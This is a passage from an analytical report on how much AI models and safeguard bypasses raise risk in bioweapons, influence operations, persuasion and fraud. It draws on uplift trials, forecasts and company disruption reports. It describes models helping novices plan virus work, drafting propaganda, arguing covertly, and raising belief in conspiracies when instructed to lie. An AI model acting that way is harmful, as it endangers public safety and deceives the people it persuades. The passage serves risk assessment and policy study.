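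Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to have at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with that power, using the same kind of one-sided test as Active Site, would take roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times the size of the groups in Active Site's trial.

The interval for the primary outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models having cut the completion rate by three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%, but are hard to reconcile with models having raised it to 33%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making this sort of claim formally, with an equivalence test. Researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large. Active Site's data would pass with a limit of five times, which Vaccaro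 and colleagues give as an example, but would fail with a limit of two times.

A limit of five seems too generous for pandemics. If everybody who wanted to cause one became twice as likely to succeed, expected harm from those people would double, and "no significant uplift" would describe that poorly. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in the lab in eight weeks, but may well have helped them somewhat.

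The trial also didn't require participants to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the separate tasks into one project, and its DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. Its results overstate how much a model raises an attacker's overall chance of success if the model can't help with buying equipment, but understate it if models are especially good at planning and logistics.

### Why computer-based tasks show larger gains

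In the same month as the Active Site results, researchers at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio published a study with a very different headline. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. ("In silico" means on a computer.)

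The 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and worked on design and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase, which is still large. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

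The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten participants answered most of the questions, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without models. The other 47 typically did one coding or design task each, either with or without models. A few unusually good or bad participants could therefore have affected the results, though probably not enough to produce a gap this wide.

Both studies used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, so the difference between their results can't be due to newer models. It can't be due to safeguards either, because they were on in the study that found the larger effect.

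The main reason is probably that a model can answer a question by itself but can't do the laboratory work. On most of the tests, the best model alone outscored novices who had models to help them, which suggests that many participants gained by passing on the model's answers and lost marks when they overruled them. In a laboratory, the person also has to put a correct answer into practice, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. A novice who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones may spend a week following bad advice.

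Active Site's internet-only group also had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and many instructional videos, so its members could learn by practising. Zhang and colleagues' internet-only group had only hours, and search engines don't directly answer many of the questions it was given. On the one task where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, novices with models had no advantage, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2% for those without. That task had problems, including an accidental omission from the participants' instructions, but the result fits the idea that models help most when the difficulty is finding and selecting information.

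Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduced misuse. The figure doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it comes from what participants wrote, and someone who never mentioned a refusal may never have asked for anything a safeguard would block. It does suggest that the measured uplift is close to what the same people would have got from models without safeguards.

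The two studies can both be right, because models had greatly improved what novices could work out but had done much less for what they could physically make. A large gain on a written test is therefore not enough to determine how much a bypass raises the chance of a successful attack.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has run a series of trials with biologists with doctorates or equivalent training, and reports them in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. Participants write a full plan for rebuilding a difficult virus, and graders score the plan, but nobody carries it out. Eighteen of the points graders check are critical, meaning an error on any one would make the whole procedure fail.

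For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two warning levels in advance: an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures per plan. Participants with the model scored an average of 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the internet-only group's score, and made an average of 5.8 critical failures per plan. For earlier models, the score ratio was 1.82 (Claude Opus 4) and 1.32 (Claude Sonnet 3.7).

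An average of 0.678 would have reached the first warning level. With ten people in one group and eleven in the other, a gap of 0.01 is far too small to distinguish from chance, so the trial gave almost no reason to treat 1.97 differently from 2.

A ratio is also an awkward measure for a score with a maximum. The control group averaged about 0.34, so even a perfect plan would have given a ratio just under 3. A ratio of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect, was impossible. The highest possible ratio falls further as control groups improve with better search tools or more days to work.

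The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April 2026, describes the next published trial, which compared four groups. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. The fourth group consisted of five runs in which the model worked as an agent without a human participant. People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than the internet group. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the agent averaged 4.0.

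Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, with 6.6 failures against 5.6 (the later card's figure; the original gave 5.8). The newer model probably isn't worse at biology, because its users had three days instead of four, and groups of ten can differ by this much through luck. The same caution applies to the improvement with Mythos Preview.

The result of 4.3 failures would have triggered the warning under the earlier threshold of 4.5, but Anthropic had lowered the threshold to 1.8, so the result was not close to triggering it. Anthropic had said beforehand that it might revise its thresholds, which it considered very cautious because one critical failure is enough to ruin a plan. That reason is fair, and no participant produced a complete plan. The best plan had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Even so, a warning threshold loses much of its value if the developer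 changes it before the first model that would have crossed it. Anthropic still put strong classifiers on Mythos Preview because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with only basic technical training make known weapons.

The average number of failures can understate how quickly the danger grows. If the 18 critical points were independent and equally hard, an average of 5.8 failures would mean that about one plan in 1,100 had none. At an average of 4.3, about one in 140 would have none, and at 1.8, about one in seven. These figures are only illustrative, because real failures tend to cluster on the hardest points. Still, a drop of a quarter in the average could matter much more than it seems to, so the share of plans with no critical failure would be a better measure.

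Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a new kind of catastrophe. Graders found that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model tended to elaborate on unworkable ideas without challenging them, which could waste an attacker's time.

### Newer models and a moving baseline

Several generations of models have appeared since the Active Site trial. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model didn't cross the company's threshold for novel weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so a universal bypass of its biology protections would presumably make the same help available.

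The system card for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, relies more on expert opinion than on controlled trials. Anthropic reports that biology experts gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. One of three chemistry experts gave it 0. In a review of the decision, MCNAIR objects that so much depended on so few people, possibly under ten.

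In one harmless exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and one of the microbiologists' teams got the highest mark for innovation. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

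That looks like strong capability uplift for people trained in a neighbouring field. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the uplift was. A good microbiologist with a library might have done nearly as well, even if the participants believed otherwise.

Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold for novel weapons over the same months. The Mythos Preview card set the threshold at whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team, but states that many models already met this standard if it was read literally. By Mythos 5.1, the threshold was whether a model could replace scarce experts whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is clearer, but it leaves a good deal of uplift below the threshold, including anything that only makes existing experts faster.

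In November 2026 another developer, Reflection, published a trial with novices in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants used either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model, to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and their plans were supposed to cover 14 areas needed for success in a laboratory. The comparison with Kimi K3 gives the study a post-AI baseline, but the study was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Reflection is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models.

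Attackers can probably now download an open-weight model about as capable as those in the Active Site trial. The trial's results therefore describe the present baseline better than they describe the effect of a bypass. Measuring what bypassing a current leading model adds would require a laboratory trial in which one group uses that model with its safeguards off and the other uses the best open-weight model.

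Such trials are slow. One of Active Site's senior authors, writing for METR, says the trial cost $1.9m and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. This would work for hosted models, whose developers can tighten safeguards if a trial finds worrying uplift, but the results would come too late for an open-weight model.

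### From laboratory success to outbreaks

A trial estimates one part of an attack's chance of success. To link that estimate to deaths, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues first asked them to predict the Active Site results, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did.

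Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1tn of damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the trial results, 26 of the 65 people who replied again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

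Parry and colleagues then described hypothetical results for a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group (a fivefold uplift), the median risk rose to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

The risk grows more slowly than the success rate because much of it doesn't depend on novices. Suppose that 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% risk rises in proportion to success in the trial, and the other 0.2 points, from accidents and from people who don't need the help, stays the same. A fivefold increase in success then gives a risk of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7%, and a tenfold increase gives 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2%, which is close to the forecasts. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and some probably took a high novice score as a sign that models were helping skilled people too.

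If the annual probability of an outbreak rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, that adds 400 expected deaths a year for an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people, and 40,000 for one that would kill 10 million. Most of the expected harm therefore depends on how bad the worst outbreaks could be, which no uplift trial measures.

These forecasts are opinions about an event with very little history, and nobody will be able to check the 0.3% against what happens in 2028. The forecasts of future trials are easier to test. The median forecaster expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. That would be slow progress, whereas Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written tests have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations. If 25% of people with models completed the core tasks in a trial in the near future, that would be evidence that the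 outbreak estimates were too low as well.

### Novices or experts

Most public concern is about novices, and the largest trial studied them, but some people who study biological risk think experts matter more. A skilled user knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and already has access to a laboratory, so experts should benefit from a better model first. If developers wait until novices succeed in a trial before strengthening safeguards, experts may already have had dangerous help for years.

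Two past cases give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo put people with advanced scientific training in charge of its biological weapons programme, but it still failed. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Aum is the more worrying case for AI because its members had money, motivation and some relevant education, but lacked specific know-how that a model might now supply.

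Novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause a pandemic if they thought they could. There would then be 300 would-be attackers among 300 million people without advanced training, and 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

That ratio is conceivable. If an expert's chance is 10% and a novice's is one in 100,000, the expected number of successes is 0.02 from the experts and 0.003 from the novices. If a bypassed model raises the novice's chance to one in 10,000, the novices' total rises to 0.03, which is more than the experts'. A trial with 153 people could not detect that change directly, because there would probably be no successes in either group. Researchers can only estimate such small chances from results on the separate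 steps, which is a good reason to record how far participants get as well as whether they finish.

The calculation also assumes that both groups are equally likely to want to attack, and that every would-be attacker tries. Many of the 300 would give up, run out of money or attract police attention. A few might recruit somebody with the skills they lack. The same gain in skill can also add many capable people or hardly any, as the earlier example of a skill threshold showed.

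It is unclear whether experts or novices gain more from a model. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts' accuracy improved more than students', though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Experts who tested Mythos Preview told Anthropic that it helped most where they knew least, but one warned that people are worst at noticing errors in subjects they don't know. Users who could challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its mistakes, while the others carried them forward.

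The greatest danger may come from people with some university training in biology, who fall between complete novices and people with doctorates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also greatly outnumber people with doctorates. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells. But nearly all the participants were beginners at laboratory work, so the trial couldn't show how much a model helps somebody who has spent a year or two in a laboratory.

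Trials with experienced biologists would be harder to run than trials with novices. Their skills may vary much more, so chance can easily put the better ones in the same group. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks in random order, one with the model and one without, and compare the two results. The METR post adds that success is harder to define when the work is new than when it follows a known procedure, and that research with dangerous uses needs closer oversight. It recommends starting pilots now.

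## Volume and persuasion in influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind it, often through fake accounts, imitation news sites or forged documents. Anyone who can write can write propaganda, whereas in a biology laboratory the main uncertainty is whether a novice can finish the work at all. Language models have made the writing almost free, but the evidence so far suggests that writing was not what limited most of these operations.

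### From writing to changed opinions

An influence operation has to write its material, distribute it, get people's attention and then change their opinions. Suppose it publishes 1,000 posts, each post appears in 200 people's feeds, 5% of those people read it, and one reader in 1,000 changes their mind. The posts get 10,000 readings and change ten minds. If a model writes 50,000 posts and each one reaches 200 new people, the operation changes 500 minds. But if its accounts reach only the same people, who have no more time to read than before, the 50,000 posts still get about 10,000 readings in total and change about ten minds.

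In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) judged three common fears that arose when chatbots became popular to be overblown: that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better fitted to each reader. More content has little effect, they argued, if people already have access to far more misinformation than they want to read. Better content may not help much either, because polish can conflict with a propagandist's other aims, such as seeming authentic; a blurry phone video can look more genuine than a professional one. On personalised content, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, explains that AI does little to improve the infrastructure for targeting individuals, and that most recipients don't pay attention to the messages.

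The 2024 elections were the first big test. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. Models have since become far more persuasive. Simon (2026) accepts this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, but now puts more weight on how hard it is to get anyone's attention.

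### What a propagandist saves

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates how much money a model would save a propagandist who needs large numbers of short social media posts. The cost of a human-written post is the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts they write in an hour. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations suggested hourly wages of $1.41 to $9.53 and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost over those ranges is about 44 cents per post.

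A model could generate the same post for less than 3 cents even at 2023 prices, but most propagandists would want a person to check it. Musser therefore adds two quantities. One is α, the number of times faster a person can prompt for and review a post than write it. The other is *p*, the share of the model's drafts that are usable. Rejected drafts take up reviewing time too, so each usable post costs

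(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) / *p*

where *IC* is the cost of generating one draft.

If a person reviews drafts five times as fast as they write posts, each draft costs 8.8 cents to review, plus about 1 cent to generate. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a usable post costs about 13 cents, which is 31 cents, or 70%, less than one written by a person. Over ten million posts, the saving is about $3.1m. Musser's average estimate of the saving for a campaign of that size is $3m, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4m. Ten million posts is realistic for a government. Musser estimates from data released by Twitter that operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each posted at least 15 million.

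A model can save money even if most of its drafts are unusable, because generating each draft costs so little. Using one is cheaper whenever α is greater than about 1/*p*. For example, a reviewer who works five times as fast as a writer can throw away almost four drafts in five and still save money. Musser tried review speeds from two to ten times writing speed and found that, on average, a model breaks even when 25% of its drafts are usable. Refusal training lowers *p*, so bypassing it makes the model cheaper to use by raising *p* again.

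A developer can also look for propagandists among its users and close their accounts. Musser assumes that each closure costs the operation between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. Catching one draft in 1,000 would add less than a cent to the cost of a usable post. To cancel the saving of 31 cents, the developer would have to catch about one draft in 30, which is close to Musser's average of 4%.

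Monitoring achieves much less if the propagandist can switch to an open-weight model. Suppose 70% of that model's drafts are usable, compared with 75% for the hosted one. A usable post then costs 14 cents instead of 13.1, so the propagandist will switch as soon as monitoring adds more than 0.9 cents a post. Over ten million posts, monitoring can cost them at most about $93,000. Musser's figures for similar pairs of models are higher, from under $250,000 in one calculation to an average of $740,000 in another, but still well below the $3m that AI saves. Small operations may stay with a hosted model. Musser puts the cost of adapting an open one at about $600, which is worth paying only for a campaign of more than about 100,000 posts.

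Propagandists don't always choose the cheapest method, however. Musser notes that some Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which suggests that their operators hadn't switched to an open model and weren't reading their posts before publishing them.

The calculation covers only the cost of writing. Running a network of fake accounts without getting caught may cost more. If writing takes up 20% of an operation's budget, cutting writing costs by 70% saves 14% of the budget, enough to expand the operation by about 16%. Models have become cheaper and more reliable since 2023, so propagandists can probably now save nearly all of their writing costs. In this example, even free writing would let the operation grow by only 25%.

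### One propaganda site before and after AI

In December 2023, BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed a website called DCWeekly as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. The site's operators had started using AI partway through its life. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, treated this change as a natural experiment and compared the site's articles from before and after it.

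Wack and colleagues examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the propaganda site's output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. To measure persuasiveness, the researchers had people read articles from before and after the site began using AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the articles written with AI were no less credible or persuasive than the earlier ones.

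Twice as many articles with the same effect on each reader is about as pure a real-world case of volume uplift as we are likely to find. But the study compared one site with its own past, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of extra money or new orders the operators might have received at about the same time. The survey also measured the effect only on people whom researchers had asked to read the articles, so it can't show whether twice as many articles attracted twice as many readers.

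The operators could presumably have increased their output much more than twofold, since another article would have cost them very little. Perhaps they wanted to look like a normal news site, which doesn't publish thousands of stories a day, or perhaps they had no way of getting more articles read.

### The Russian and Iranian operations

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group and an Iranian group whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. Both hid behind people or organisations that appeared independent.

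The Russian group worked mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, and hired local staff who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. These employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using its models to create campaign material. OpenAI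 nevertheless rated this operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same group generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

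So the same people using the same model got little from mass commenting and probably much more from articles in outlets that already had readers. The articles depended on persuading a few editors, and fluency may decide whether a pitch succeeds. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reports that the company credited AI with giving the operators greater linguistic fluency and editorial ability as well as scale and efficiency. Fluency is a form of capability uplift if the operators couldn't have written publishable English without the model. But a competent translator could have given them much the same help, so compared with hiring one, using the model mainly saved them time and money. OpenAI found it striking that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

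Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, had so much trouble getting attention that its operators turned to media and fact-checking organisations for it. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes how they emailed hundreds of these organisations examples of their own fakes and asked them to investigate. When fact-checkers call the material false, they also show it to an audience the operators couldn't reach themselves.

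Reports from AI companies are incomplete. OpenAI can describe only operations that use its models and that it catches, so the most careful operators may be missing. The internal reports it found are also weak evidence of success, because people who write to a superior have good reason to exaggerate. But Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these internal reports provide information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia, a benefit that Musser's cost model doesn't count. Closing an account may set an operation back by only an hour of work, but the account's records can expose the people behind the operation. Investigators get no such records when an operation runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

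### How persuasive AI can be

These operations mostly used AI to write posts, articles and reports. A model can also argue with people one at a time, and it does this very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

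| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results didn't improve significantly, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

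The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to similar message lengths and delays. Normally it replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely (*R*² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were largely unable to tell when their partner's claims were false.

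Counted by conversation, the AI's lead is capability uplift, but counted by claim, the AI may just be faster.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

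The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

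Participants in the experiments were also paid for their attention. They earned about £12 an hour, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, so each person received about £2.80. An operation that paid a million people at that rate would spend £2.8m on their time alone. An operation that can't pay has to find people willing to argue with a stranger for a quarter of an hour for nothing, and those people may be unusually hard to persuade.

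AI's advantage shrinks when researchers include the cost of reaching people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, accounted for both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon reports the resulting estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI and $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with a fixed budget could therefore use AI to persuade between a third more people and about twice as many, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the fiftyfold increase that cheap writing might suggest.

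Personalising messages has added little to their persuasiveness in experiments. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain and 19 models, in which packing answers with facts made models more persuasive but fitting them to a person's attitudes and demographics did little. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that targeted or interactive messages persuaded people much more than a single generic message. The results differ on conversation, which in the British study was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message, depending on the model.

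### Eight weeks of covert argument

If people won't volunteer for a political argument, an operator might try to slip one into their existing conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

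Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

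The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject arose, and many people may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The effect may therefore have been small mainly because people saw few arguments, rather than because covert arguments work poorly. The reason matters little for estimating harm in practice, unless an operator can find a subject that comes up more often.

A small effect can change more minds than a large one if it reaches enough people. If 10 million people used a chatbot that covertly moved opinion by 1 point, about 100,000 would change sides. If 100,000 willing people had an open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points, only 21,000 would. But somebody who bypasses the safeguards on their own account gains no control over what the chatbot tells other people. Covert persuasion on that scale would require the cooperation of the developer, or of a company that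 runs a popular service built on the model, so a bypass does almost nothing to enable it.

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have focused too much on the effect of each message and too little on how many people see it. Real-world evidence is consistent with this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue champions, but finds no evidence that they are changing minds on a large scale. However, outsiders would struggle to detect successful persuasion in private messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations have started using AI to hold two-way conversations, so it may be too early to expect clear results.

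### Harm without persuasion

This section has so far measured an operation by how many individuals it persuades. Some people who worry about volume think this misses much of the harm.

One concern is that AI can run many fake personas that seem to agree. A single comment may persuade nobody, but a hundred similar ones can make a fringe opinion look common, and people who disagree may then keep quiet. In *Generative Propaganda Explained*, Wang mentions a report that Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected more than 500,000 AI-generated or manipulated posts linked to China in early 2025. Wang describes such operations as attempts to change what feels normal. Experiments with one persuader and one listener can't measure the effect of many personas appearing to agree.

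Fake comments still have to be seen to create a false consensus, and so few people saw the Iranian group's comments that they could hardly have made any view look popular. Platforms differ in how much they do about fake accounts. RSN reports that Bluesky had suspended 65% of those belonging to Operation Overload, while researchers complained that X had taken minimal action. The danger seems greatest in small communities. On a local forum with 30 regular members, 20 fake ones could dominate a discussion, and before AI hardly anyone would have paid people to write for so small an audience.

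Another concern is that operators may write for machines. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) says that people design much of the synthetic content online to grab attention or rank high in search results. If a search engine or chatbot picks up a false claim, it delivers the claim to people who ask about the subject, so the operator doesn't need to build an audience. The claim might also enter the training data for new models. As Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check, "If something is repeated enough in the data, it will become a fact."

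How well this works probably depends on the subject. If an operation publishes 500 false pages about an obscure local dispute that has five reliable ones, it has written 99% of what exists. On a subject with a million pages, the same 500 make up 0.05%. Search companies and AI developers don't simply count pages and can give more weight to sources they trust, so these percentages overstate the operator's influence. The eight-week experiment is also somewhat reassuring, because a chatbot that occasionally repeats a planted claim should change fewer political opinions than one that argues deliberately. But people may accept a false fact about something unfamiliar more easily than an argument against an opinion they already hold.

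The vaguest concern is general distrust. If people know that anyone can fake an article or a recording, they may stop believing real ones, and a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. An operation could cause this harm even if nobody believed what it published. Distrust of this kind is very hard to measure, and trust in news can also fall for other reasons. Public alarm about AI could itself cause some of the distrust, in which case exaggerating the success of influence operations would add to it.

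Lower writing costs may also increase the number of operators. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, says he believes AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. Axios also reports that three US agencies had cut the offices that shared information about foreign operations with companies. More operators facing fewer investigators could do more harm even if each operator is no more capable than before. But they would still compete for the same limited attention. Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and think AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform them.

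The case for harm seems stronger for small forums and obscure subjects than for mass persuasion, because the operator faces little competition in those two areas. Researchers have also studied them least.

### Whether the operations needed a bypass

These operations used AI mostly for ordinary office work. Honest users also improve articles, translate comments, pitch to editors and report to managers every day, and a model that refused these tasks would be useless. Antoniuk mentions no jailbreak in either of the operations OpenAI described. Both groups did evade one safeguard, OpenAI's ban on access from Russia, by using VPNs to disguise their location.

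A model might refuse to forge a leaked document if the user explained the purpose, but the user can ask for a formal letter without saying what it is for. Propagandists can also mislead people without lying, by presenting only the true facts that favor their side. A model that refused to write one-sided material would also have to refuse political campaigns and charities.

Outright falsehoods are easier for a developer to block, but many models don't block them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The researchers left the models' standard safeguards in place and only gave them instructions that allowed lying. Several leading models substantially increased belief in the conspiracy. A later correction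 reversed the effect, and the conversations had little effect on what participants wrote in mock social media posts, so the false beliefs might not have spread far.

One model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time, which shows that a developer can prevent this kind of use, at least by people who don't try to get around the refusals. But a propagandist can switch to another model. Suppose GPT-5.2 refuses so often that only 5% of its drafts are usable. That is far below Musser's break-even point of 25%, so nobody would use it for propaganda. A complete bypass could raise the share to 95%, but if an open-weight model already produces usable drafts 90% of the time, the bypass could still save the propagandist less than a cent a post.

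A bypass would matter more if hosted models became much better than open ones at something that influence operations find difficult. Writing is no longer difficult for them, but holding thousands of persuasive conversations at once or running a network of fake accounts without detection might be, because those tasks involve distribution and attention.

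## Fraud and sexual images, where each output does harm

Volume uplift should matter most for fraud and fake sexual images. Both methods are old, and each additional output can harm another victim, so harm can grow roughly in proportion to output. A fraudster needs only one person to answer the email, and a fake nude picture of a classmate harms that classmate even if hardly anyone sees it. An influence operation, by contrast, has to compete for attention.

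### The Grok images of January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owns. In late 2025 anyone could reply to another user's photo of a woman, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and get the altered picture as a public reply. These requests increased through December. X then launched an image-editing feature, and on December 31 Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

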